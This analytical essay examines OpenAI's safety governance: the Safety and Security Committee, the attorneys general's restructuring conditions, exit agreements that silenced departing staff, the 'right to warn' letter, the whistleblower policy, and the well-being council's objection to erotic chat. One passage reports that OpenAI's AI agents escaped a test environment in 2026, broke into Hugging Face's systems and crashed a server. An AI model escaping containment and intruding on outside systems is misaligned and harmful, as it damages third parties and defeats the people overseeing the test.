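OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Less than ten days earlier, it had dissolved its Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had left complaining that safety was losing out to "shiny products" (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

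The first committee had four directors: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. OpenAI also named five senior employees as members: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. These employees were helping to review their own departments alongside Altman, their boss.

The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI promised to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, but not on any it rejected, which would have revealed more about disagreement.

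Two more directors joined that summer. In June, OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment of Paul Nakasone, a retired general with a background in cybersecurity. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed in August, when Altman was still a member of the Safety and Security Committee.

In September OpenAI limited the committee to board directors, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer on it. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, thought Altman's removal was meant to answer concerns about conflicts of interest. OpenAI did not say so, and a spokesperson declined to discuss it with Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. By April 2025 only two of the five employees, the head of security and the chief scientist, still had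 the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

Losing its staff members made the committee more independent but also made the directors more reliant on briefings. OpenAI said company leaders would brief the directors on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the directors would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. It is unclear from OpenAI's announcement whether employees can speak to the directors without their managers present.

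OpenAI has described the committee's main power, which is to delay a release, in slightly different ways. In September 2024 the committee had this authority "along with the full board", which could mean that either could act alone or that both had to agree. OpenAI (2025) dropped those words when it described its safety commitments before an international AI summit in Paris, and said that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

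### The attorneys general's conditions

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change only after OpenAI accepted a long list of conditions.

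Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by lawyers from two advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring, counts 20 concessions and checks each against public evidence. The lawyers are not neutral, and one of them, Nathan Calvin, received a subpoena at his home as OpenAI prepared its defence against Musk. But they credit OpenAI where they find compliance and say when they cannot tell whether it complied. The table lists the conditions that matter most for dissent and oversight, with what the audit could establish about each in September 2026.

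| Condition | Public evidence in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | It holds the special shares that carry these powers |
| The company's directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security | The rule is in the company's charter, but OpenAI has not publicly defined its scope |
| The committee can require safeguards and halt releases | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
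| The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions | The contract is not public |
| The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings | Kolter holds the post; the audit presumes he has the access |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | OpenAI had not named one |
| The company supplies the Foundation with staff and resources at no cost | The agreement is not public, and no staff dedicated to oversight are known |
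| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission | The first was not yet due |

The conditions give the committee an outside authority with an interest in its survival, which Google's council and DeepMind's reviewers never had. OpenAI cannot abolish the committee without breaking a commitment to two state governments. The company's leaders must also meet regularly with the attorneys general's office, and the agreements entitle the attorney general to hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Nothing about the content of these meetings is public, so it is hard to say how closely the states are monitoring OpenAI.

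The largest weakness is the overlap between the two boards. When the audit appeared, the Foundation had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the committee halted a release and the company's directors ignored the order, the Foundation could remove them, but nine of the ten people deciding would be voting on their own seats.

Those nine have duties both to the Foundation's mission and to a company with investors. Not For Private Gain also found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for instance, runs a company whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer. He was also the only one of the ten who had served without a break since before Altman's dismissal, so researchers who study corporate boards would call the others co-opted directors. These circumstances give several directors more to lose by disagreeing,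 but they don't show that any director has put money before safety.

Observers are a partial remedy, since they attend board meetings and see the papers but cannot vote. According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Bonta's agreement gives Kolter "full observation rights" and access to what the company's board learns about safety decisions. These rights help keep him informed and spare him the divided duties of a company director, but he can only argue his case when that board makes a decision.

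The committee's resources are another concern. Its four members are part-time, and the audit found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff and may only have meant that the Foundation doesn't run experiments. Still, without their own staff, the directors would struggle to challenge a technical conclusion that the company's employees had spent weeks preparing.

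### Known delays and unpublished decisions

Kolter told O'Brien in late 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. The committee had given no public sign either way in its first year as an oversight body.

Kolter was more forthcoming when he testified in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for data had held up a model before final review. He said he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript.

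Kolter's sworn testimony is the best available evidence that the committee has an effect. The informal delays are plausible, since a reviewer who keeps asking for data often has more effect than one who threatens a veto. But he did not identify the models, the dates, the length of the delays or the safety problems. Two formal requests in about 20 months could mean that the directors stopped two dangerous launches, or that they postponed two minor ones by a few days. The lack of pushback could mean that the company was cooperative or that the requests were undemanding.

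There is no public case of the committee stopping a training run. OpenAI paused some training and testing in August 2026, when it decided that Astra, its next major model, might have hacking skills that its safety policy classes as "critical", the most dangerous category. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI announced these steps as the company's own decisions, and it is unclear whether the committee asked for them.

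The Safety and Security Committee's role in the Hugging Face incident is unclear. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI employees had connected suspicious activity with the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. That is a sensible role unless the committee had known about the warnings, in which case it would have to assess its own response.

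The episode also shows a problem with focusing on releases, because the agents did this damage before OpenAI had released the model to anyone. The attorneys general's agreements cover development as well as deployment, so the committee's remit includes internal tests. But the directors could use that remit only if they heard about problems within days and an employee deciding whether to stop a test thought the matter worth sending to them.

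The committee does not publish minutes, votes or reasons for its decisions, and OpenAI has withheld the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members have ever disagreed. OpenAI may have good security grounds for withholding the committee's reasons, but a yearly count of formal requests would reveal little. Kolter came close to providing one when answering a lawyer's questions in court.

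### The staff group and the council

Employees review models before the directors see them. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards are good enough. Company leaders can reject the group's advice, and they appoint its members under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy.

Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. A spokesperson said its leadership rotated on one-year terms to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Rotation can stop a group from becoming too comfortable with the teams it reviews, though short terms make a difficult chair easy to replace. OpenAI did not name the other members. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could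 never really tell what we had promised".

The group's duties also have less legal support than they might seem to. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European AI rules. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding when a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient. Those duties remain in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to review that framework at least once a year but, according to the audit, had not updated it for 17 months.

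Much less is known about the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that all three bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". This suggests that the council has some role in safety and that employees know it exists. The letter doesn't say who the council's members are, who appoints them, or whether it can make binding decisions. Its name suggests that it can only advise.

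### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit alignment research group. He also advised the American government's centre for testing AI models. The Foundation said he would withdraw from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role. This keeps him from testing a company he helps to govern, but the government loses his help with evaluations.

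Like Kolter, Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore appears to be the second Foundation-only director whom the attorneys general had required by late October. The Foundation linked his appointment to the commitments it made in the restructuring but did not say that it fulfilled this one. If the committee's other members stayed, his appointment brought it to five members, three of whom also sat on the company's board and could outvote him and Kolter.

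Christiano's appointment is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI chooses only directors who will not challenge it, since few companies appoint a director who describes their business as he has. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, and said that developers should slow down when necessary.

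Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* presented Christiano's statement as a criticism of the company. But Christiano said that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other directors and the company's leaders took the risks.

The Foundation welcomed him as someone "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He publicly stated his views as he took up the post, before he had a record of decisions to defend. The Foundation has not said whether he may publish a dissent if the committee approves a release he considers unsafe.

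## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter of 2024

Christiano was free to publish his doubts about the industry when he joined OpenAI's board, but until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The company warned that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused.

### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units, which are similar to shares. The units vested gradually, and employees assumed that vested units were theirs to keep. But the founding documents of the company that held the equity required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units.

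A general release usually only waives legal claims, so even an employee who read the documents carefully would probably have expected nothing worse. The release OpenAI sent to departing employees also contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the ban lasted for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Former employees therefore couldn't explain their silence, and people considering a job at OpenAI had little chance of learning what they would have to sign when they left.

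Employees came under more pressure once they resigned. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing could affect the employee's equity and that the company was "just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

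One former employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then warned him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their equity. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them. This second threat did not contradict OpenAI's later statement that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

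### What Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. He refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote online that the equity he was giving up would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and he told *The New York Times* it was worth roughly $1.7 million.

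By those figures, the family had about $2 million, only $300,000 of it outside OpenAI. Kokotajlo could sign and keep all of it but never criticise the company, or refuse and, he expected, lose nearly six times what the family would have left. These numbers are rough because nobody could be sure when he could sell his units or for how much. But few people would accept such a loss to keep the right to criticise a former employer, and according to Vox, most of those who left OpenAI gave in.

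OpenAI's record of never cancelling vested equity is weak evidence that the threat was harmless, because a company seldom has to decide whether to carry out such a threat if nearly everyone signs. Refusing to sign didn't leave Kokotajlo completely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

It is harder to tell how much criticism the agreements suppressed. Piper thought they explained why former staff were saying so little, and pointed to Jan Leike, the safety research leader, whose first public comment on leaving was "I resigned". But Leike criticised OpenAI at length a few days later, on the day Piper's story appeared. He may have been choosing his words carefully, or he may not have signed an agreement.

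### The apology and the release

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's story. He said he had not known about the provision on cancelling equity and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then obtained the founding documents, which Altman had signed in April 2023. They allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested equity of anyone who didn't sign a release or whom it dismissed, and to choose who could sell their equity. Kwon had signed a separation letter that spelled out the 60-day deadline. Altman may have been telling the truth, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, but that would mean nobody had told him about a policy that affected every departing employee. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into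 the documents without his knowledge.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. This commitment should have protected Kokotajlo's units. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released "a majority" of former staff from the clauses they had already signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

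The exception was for people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. The exception is defensible because each side had given something up. But OpenAI did not name these people or say how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because of a contract.

The announcement also left the second threat unresolved. Asked about tender offers, OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. This was only a prediction and did not mention people who criticised the company. The following month, OpenAI reportedly agreed to let current and former staff sell on equal terms.

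### The complaint to the securities regulator

In June one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces America's investment laws. SEC rules forbid agreements that discourage people from reporting possible violations to the agency. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) alleged that OpenAI's contracts stopped staff from taking legitimate safety concerns to federal regulators.

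Senator Chuck Grassley said the agreements also appeared to discourage whistleblowers from seeking compensation they were legally entitled to. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

A lawyer for the whistleblowers said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No outcome appears to be public. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence doesn't show whether it thought the agreements were legal.

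### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement terms, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that without effective government oversight, insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried the signers came from legal conduct. Legislators have since extended some protections.

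The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise these concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
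4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Eleven of the signers had worked at OpenAI, and four of them were still there. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signers were the four current OpenAI employees and two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. OpenAI's promise about equity had evidently not made all of its former employees comfortable signing publicly. The two who withheld their names may have feared for their careers or simply disliked publicity.

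The signers made few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in an accompanying *New York Times* article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were so thin, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the reason or whether the signers had nothing worse to report.

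### Trade secrets and security

The main objection to the letter is that a company cannot protect its technology if employees may criticise it openly. OpenAI makes a version of this argument, distinguishing raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It says revealing trade secrets remains forbidden, except in legally protected disclosures, because its technology affects national security. Espionage is a real threat. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

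Suppose an engineer knows that her company cut short a model's safety tests to meet a launch date. She could say publicly that she no longer trusts the company's testing, which would reveal no secrets. She could say that the tests took one week instead of six, which is confidential but of little use to a spy. Or she could publish the test results, including the prompts that defeated the safeguards, which might help an attacker.

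A non-disparagement clause forbids even the first of these statements. The security argument doesn't justify this, because a confidentiality agreement already protects the company's secrets. The letter's third principle also makes an explicit exception for trade secrets. Security is therefore not a good reason to reject most of what the signers wanted.

The objection is stronger against the fourth principle. The letter says that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it before going public. These limits would normally rule out publishing the prompts. But the letter doesn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee who lost an internal argument might sincerely think the process had failed and go public, and the disclosure could not be undone.

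The best answer is probably the independent organisation proposed in the letter. If a company agreed in advance on a body that could read confidential evidence, the engineer could have her claim checked without publishing it. Until then, the letter's proposals would leave employees free to report their concerns to the public, which a company would understandably hesitate to accept.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

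Employees can also use confidential information to warn that security is too weak. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members later that year, after a hacker broke into OpenAI, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carries a Reuters report.

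OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about safety and security, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at OpenAI. He also said the company had formally warned him for taking his memo to the board, and later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

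An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

The two accounts could both be partly true. OpenAI might have found a breach of confidentiality and punished it more severely because Aschenbrenner had annoyed his managers. The best test would be how it treated other employees who sent similar drafts to outsiders, but that information is not public. Five people later told Reuters that staff had been warning about poor security for years, which makes his memo look more reasonable but doesn't explain why OpenAI fired him.

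The "right to warn" principles would have protected the memo he sent to directors. It is less clear whether they would have protected the document he sent to outside researchers, because the letter's private channels were a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and did not include individual researchers an employee trusted.

### The "raising concerns" policy

OpenAI introduced an anonymous reporting line in April 2024 and published its "raising concerns" policy in October. In the policy, OpenAI promised not to retaliate against anyone who reported a concern in good faith, and said that staff could go to government agencies. But it treated objections to launches and research plans as business disagreements unless they alleged misconduct, and sent them to the teams responsible for the subject (OpenAI, 2024). The people who had approved a legal product could therefore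 end up judging an employee's complaint that it was dangerous.

OpenAI (2026) published the current version in January. It runs to 13 pages and has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as insufficient safeguards and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. Staff can raise these concerns with the compliance team, openly or anonymously. The team consults experts on the subject and may refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, or may conclude that the right people are already making the decision.

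AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive any frontier lab had published. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it also found that the policy gave employees no right of appeal, no way to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee and no assurance that they could enforce the company's promises in court.

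AIWI praised the policy's new deadlines, which include acknowledging a report within two business days and giving an update within 30 days. However, the policy lists these deadlines only for misconduct reports. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell an anonymous reporter when its review is over, and it says this review is not a formal investigation. The new policy also no longer includes a 2024 rule that forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. Instead, OpenAI says it cannot access the data that would identify them.

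Employees may report to outside authorities, including regulators, Congress and California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. These authorities do not include journalists or independent safety organisations. An appendix for the European Union notes that the law there protects public disclosure in limited circumstances.

The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed three members of its safety teams in October 2026, and that the three dispute this explanation. An employee who wants an outside expert to check a technical concern has to work out alone how much she can safely reveal.

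## OpenAI's well-being council and the plan for erotic chat

OpenAI can consult outside experts much more freely than its employees can. In October 2025 it set up a council of specialists in technology and mental health. Three months later the members reportedly objected unanimously to erotic chat, which Sam Altman had already promised the public. The council had no power to stop it, so the episode is a useful test of how much influence advice has when it conflicts with a company's plans.

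### The council and its members

OpenAI introduced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. It had already been consulting many of the members informally, for example about parental controls and the wording of alerts to parents when a teenager may be in distress. It then looked for more experts in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the council's eight original members. David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital and Mathilde Cerioli of the nonprofit everyone.AI study how technology affects children. Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech and David Mohr of Northwestern University work on technology and mental health. The others were Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College; Andrew Przybylski of Oxford; Sara Johansen of Stanford; and Robert Ross, a former paediatrician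 who had run a large health foundation.

OpenAI chose all eight council members. It asked them to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and promised recurring meetings. The council was advisory, since OpenAI kept responsibility for the decisions. In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention pay, terms of office or whether members could discuss their advice in public.

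ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* repeated a criticism, first made by the technology site Ars Technica, that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention. This was a serious omission because some families blamed OpenAI's chatbot for their children's deaths. OpenAI had clinicians experienced in crisis intervention in a separate network of physicians, but they were not on the council when it discussed erotic chat.

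### A promise on the same day

OpenAI was interested in allowing erotica before it set up the council. In May 2024 it said it was exploring whether it could responsibly do so "in age-appropriate contexts" (Michigan Public, 2024). *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI relaxed its ChatGPT guidelines in February 2025 to permit written erotica in some circumstances.

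Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. He wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax most restrictions. The Wall Street Journal later reported that he had not told his staff in advance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council had held its first session the week before, but it is unclear whether anyone mentioned the plan there.

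Altman argued that adults should be free to use AI as they like. He told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films, according to Fortune (2025). His position is reasonable, since adults can legally buy erotic novels and other companies already offered sexual chatbots, some with fewer safeguards than OpenAI was proposing. The council's objection centred on the fact that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can reply to its users and remember what they confided earlier.

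OpenAI delayed the feature's planned December launch. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said that month she expected it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts*.

### The council's objection

OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, by then known as "adult mode", in January 2026. The members opposed it because they thought that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

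The Journal published this account in March, and summaries of its article differ on some details. Keegan writes in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* that the members were "furious" after OpenAI told them about its decision. According to The Decoder, the company told them it would go ahead despite their concerns. In both versions, OpenAI seems to have made the decision before it told the council. The Decoder also refers to a unanimous vote, but the other summaries describe only a unanimous objection, so the members may have all spoken against the plan in a meeting without voting.

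The members' two objections need different remedies. Better age checks could keep out more teenagers, but they wouldn't help a lonely 40-year-old man who stops seeing his friends. If the council was right about dependence, OpenAI would have had to change how the chatbot behaved with adults or give up the feature.

OpenAI had planned to limit the feature to erotic text, without images, audio or video, and a spokesperson called the result smut "rather than pornography", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The company also said it would encourage users to seek real-world relationships. Some employees shared the council's worry about attachment and added that people might use the feature compulsively or ask for increasingly extreme material.

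### What a 12% error would mean

OpenAI planned to rely on software that uses people's behaviour on ChatGPT to estimate whether they are under 18. The Journal reported that this software was at one point classing about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week, so at that rate it would have classed about 12 million of them as adults.

That is an estimate of how many minors the system would have mistaken for adults, and not all of them would have asked for erotica. The error rate may also have changed since. Later that month the Financial Times put it at more than 10%, which would still mean over 10 million minors. OpenAI replied that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Both claims may be true, but the same error rate does more harm at a company with more young users. At a rate of 12%, a chatbot with one million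 young users would mistake 120,000 of them for adults.

OpenAI had also promised to treat people as under 18 whenever it was not confident of their age. This would not have caught the 12%, because the software had already judged them to be adults. OpenAI could have made the software more cautious, but then it would have mistaken more adults for teenagers. Adults were already complaining about such mistakes when OpenAI introduced age prediction worldwide, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

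ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so roughly 700 million were adults. If the software mistook only 5% of them for teenagers, 35 million people would have been limited to the teen version until they proved their age, for example by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

Requiring proof of age from everyone who wanted erotica would have been safer for children but worse for adults' privacy. Altman's phrase "verified adults" suggested such a check, but The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI was relying on age predictions instead of firm identity checks. The 12% figure is most alarming if the report is correct, because a 15-year-old misjudged as an adult might have faced no further obstacle.

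### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March 2026, before the Journal's article about the council. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personalisation. He added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, according to *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* in Tom's Guide.

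*Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, by Tangermann, noted that the Journal's article suggested the launch was then about a month away. On 25 March, however, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, and the company confirmed it. According to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding.

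The plan is still on hold, as far as the public record shows. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026) found no launch date and reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI has not said that it has permanently abandoned the idea.

The council's objection was probably not enough by itself to cause the delay, since OpenAI had heard it in January and was still preparing to launch in March. Some coverage nevertheless gave the council much of the credit. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* attributed the delay to "significant internal pushback from safety advisers".

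Several other things had gone wrong by then. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers struggled to make them produce it reliably. When the training data included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web wrote that this objection may have been the decisive one. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused a scandal by generating sexual images of real people, including children.

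OpenAI was also dropping products that its executives saw as distractions. It announced the end of Sora, its video app, in the same week that it shelved adult mode. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, the company classed both as "side quests". This supports OpenAI's explanation that it had other priorities. Publicity may have hastened the final decision, but the first delay came before the Journal's article on the council, so the article can't easily explain that delay.

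The best evidence for the council's influence is OpenAI's stated reason for waiting. The company said there was too little "empirical evidence" about erotic chat and attachment to AI, which is close to the council's first objection. But employees had raised the same problem, so OpenAI may not have got the idea from the council. If the company was retreating for commercial reasons, it might also have preferred to talk about research.

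Dated internal documents could help show which of these explanations is right. If the plans from before and after the January briefing were identical, the council probably changed little at that stage. Management papers from March might show whether executives discussed the council's advice or only the age checks, the investors and the bad press.

Without those documents, outsiders can watch what OpenAI does next. If it revives the feature as soon as its age checks improve, technical problems will look like the main reason for the delay. Publishing research on dependence first and asking the council to review it would be better evidence that the members' argument mattered. If OpenAI revives the feature without better age checks or that research and review, that would suggest it had mostly been waiting for a better time.

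The council seems to have had more influence over products that OpenAI wanted its help with. Individual members helped decide which parental controls to build first, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages. OpenAI also credits the council with informing Trusted Contact, which can alert someone the user has chosen when a conversation suggests a serious safety problem. These contributions concerned how to build products that the company already intended to release. Adult mode is the only known case in which the whole council opposed a release.

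### A leak instead of a record

The public learned of the council's objection from the Journal. OpenAI has published neither the advice nor a reply to it, whereas DeepMind Health had published its answers to its reviewers eight years earlier. Without the Journal's sources, people would have known only that OpenAI had a council of experts and planned to offer erotica, and some would have assumed that the experts approved.

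The leak revealed a memorable phrase from one unnamed member but little of the reasoning behind it. The summaries don't cover whether any member would have accepted the feature under stricter conditions, or how OpenAI's staff answered the point about dependence. Requiring OpenAI to publish the council's advice and respond to it would have provided this information without naming individual members.

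Unanimity gave the members some protection. OpenAI could not have removed the dissenters without removing the whole council, and it had no supporters on the council to quote. A single objector would have been easier to replace, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement.

By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed only six council members. It no longer listed Johansen or Przybylski and gave no reason for the change. Johansen now works for OpenAI, whose *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) identifies her as head of mental health and well-being product policy. If she joined the unanimous objection, her appointment suggests that OpenAI did not hold it against her. She may have more influence over products as an employee, but she is no longer an independent adviser, and other members may wonder whether their advice could affect their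 chances of a job at the company.

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, had also opposed adult mode, according to the Journal. OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence in early January 2026, the same month it briefed the council. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that the company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague.

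Beiermeister told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." OpenAI said that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company", according to Landymore's summary of the story for the website Futurism.

The timing is suggestive but proves little. Someone who opposes a company's plans can also mistreat a colleague, and the company would have to act on a valid complaint whatever her views. But a company could also use a weak complaint as a pretext to remove a critic. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before Beiermeister objected to the plan, and whether someone independent of her managers investigated. Neither is public, and OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep a discrimination complaint confidential.

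Her former colleagues may not know these details either, and some could reasonably conclude that opposing adult mode was risky. Another senior employee left over the plan and then told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Because he spoke after leaving, his example doesn't show that people still working at OpenAI felt free to object.

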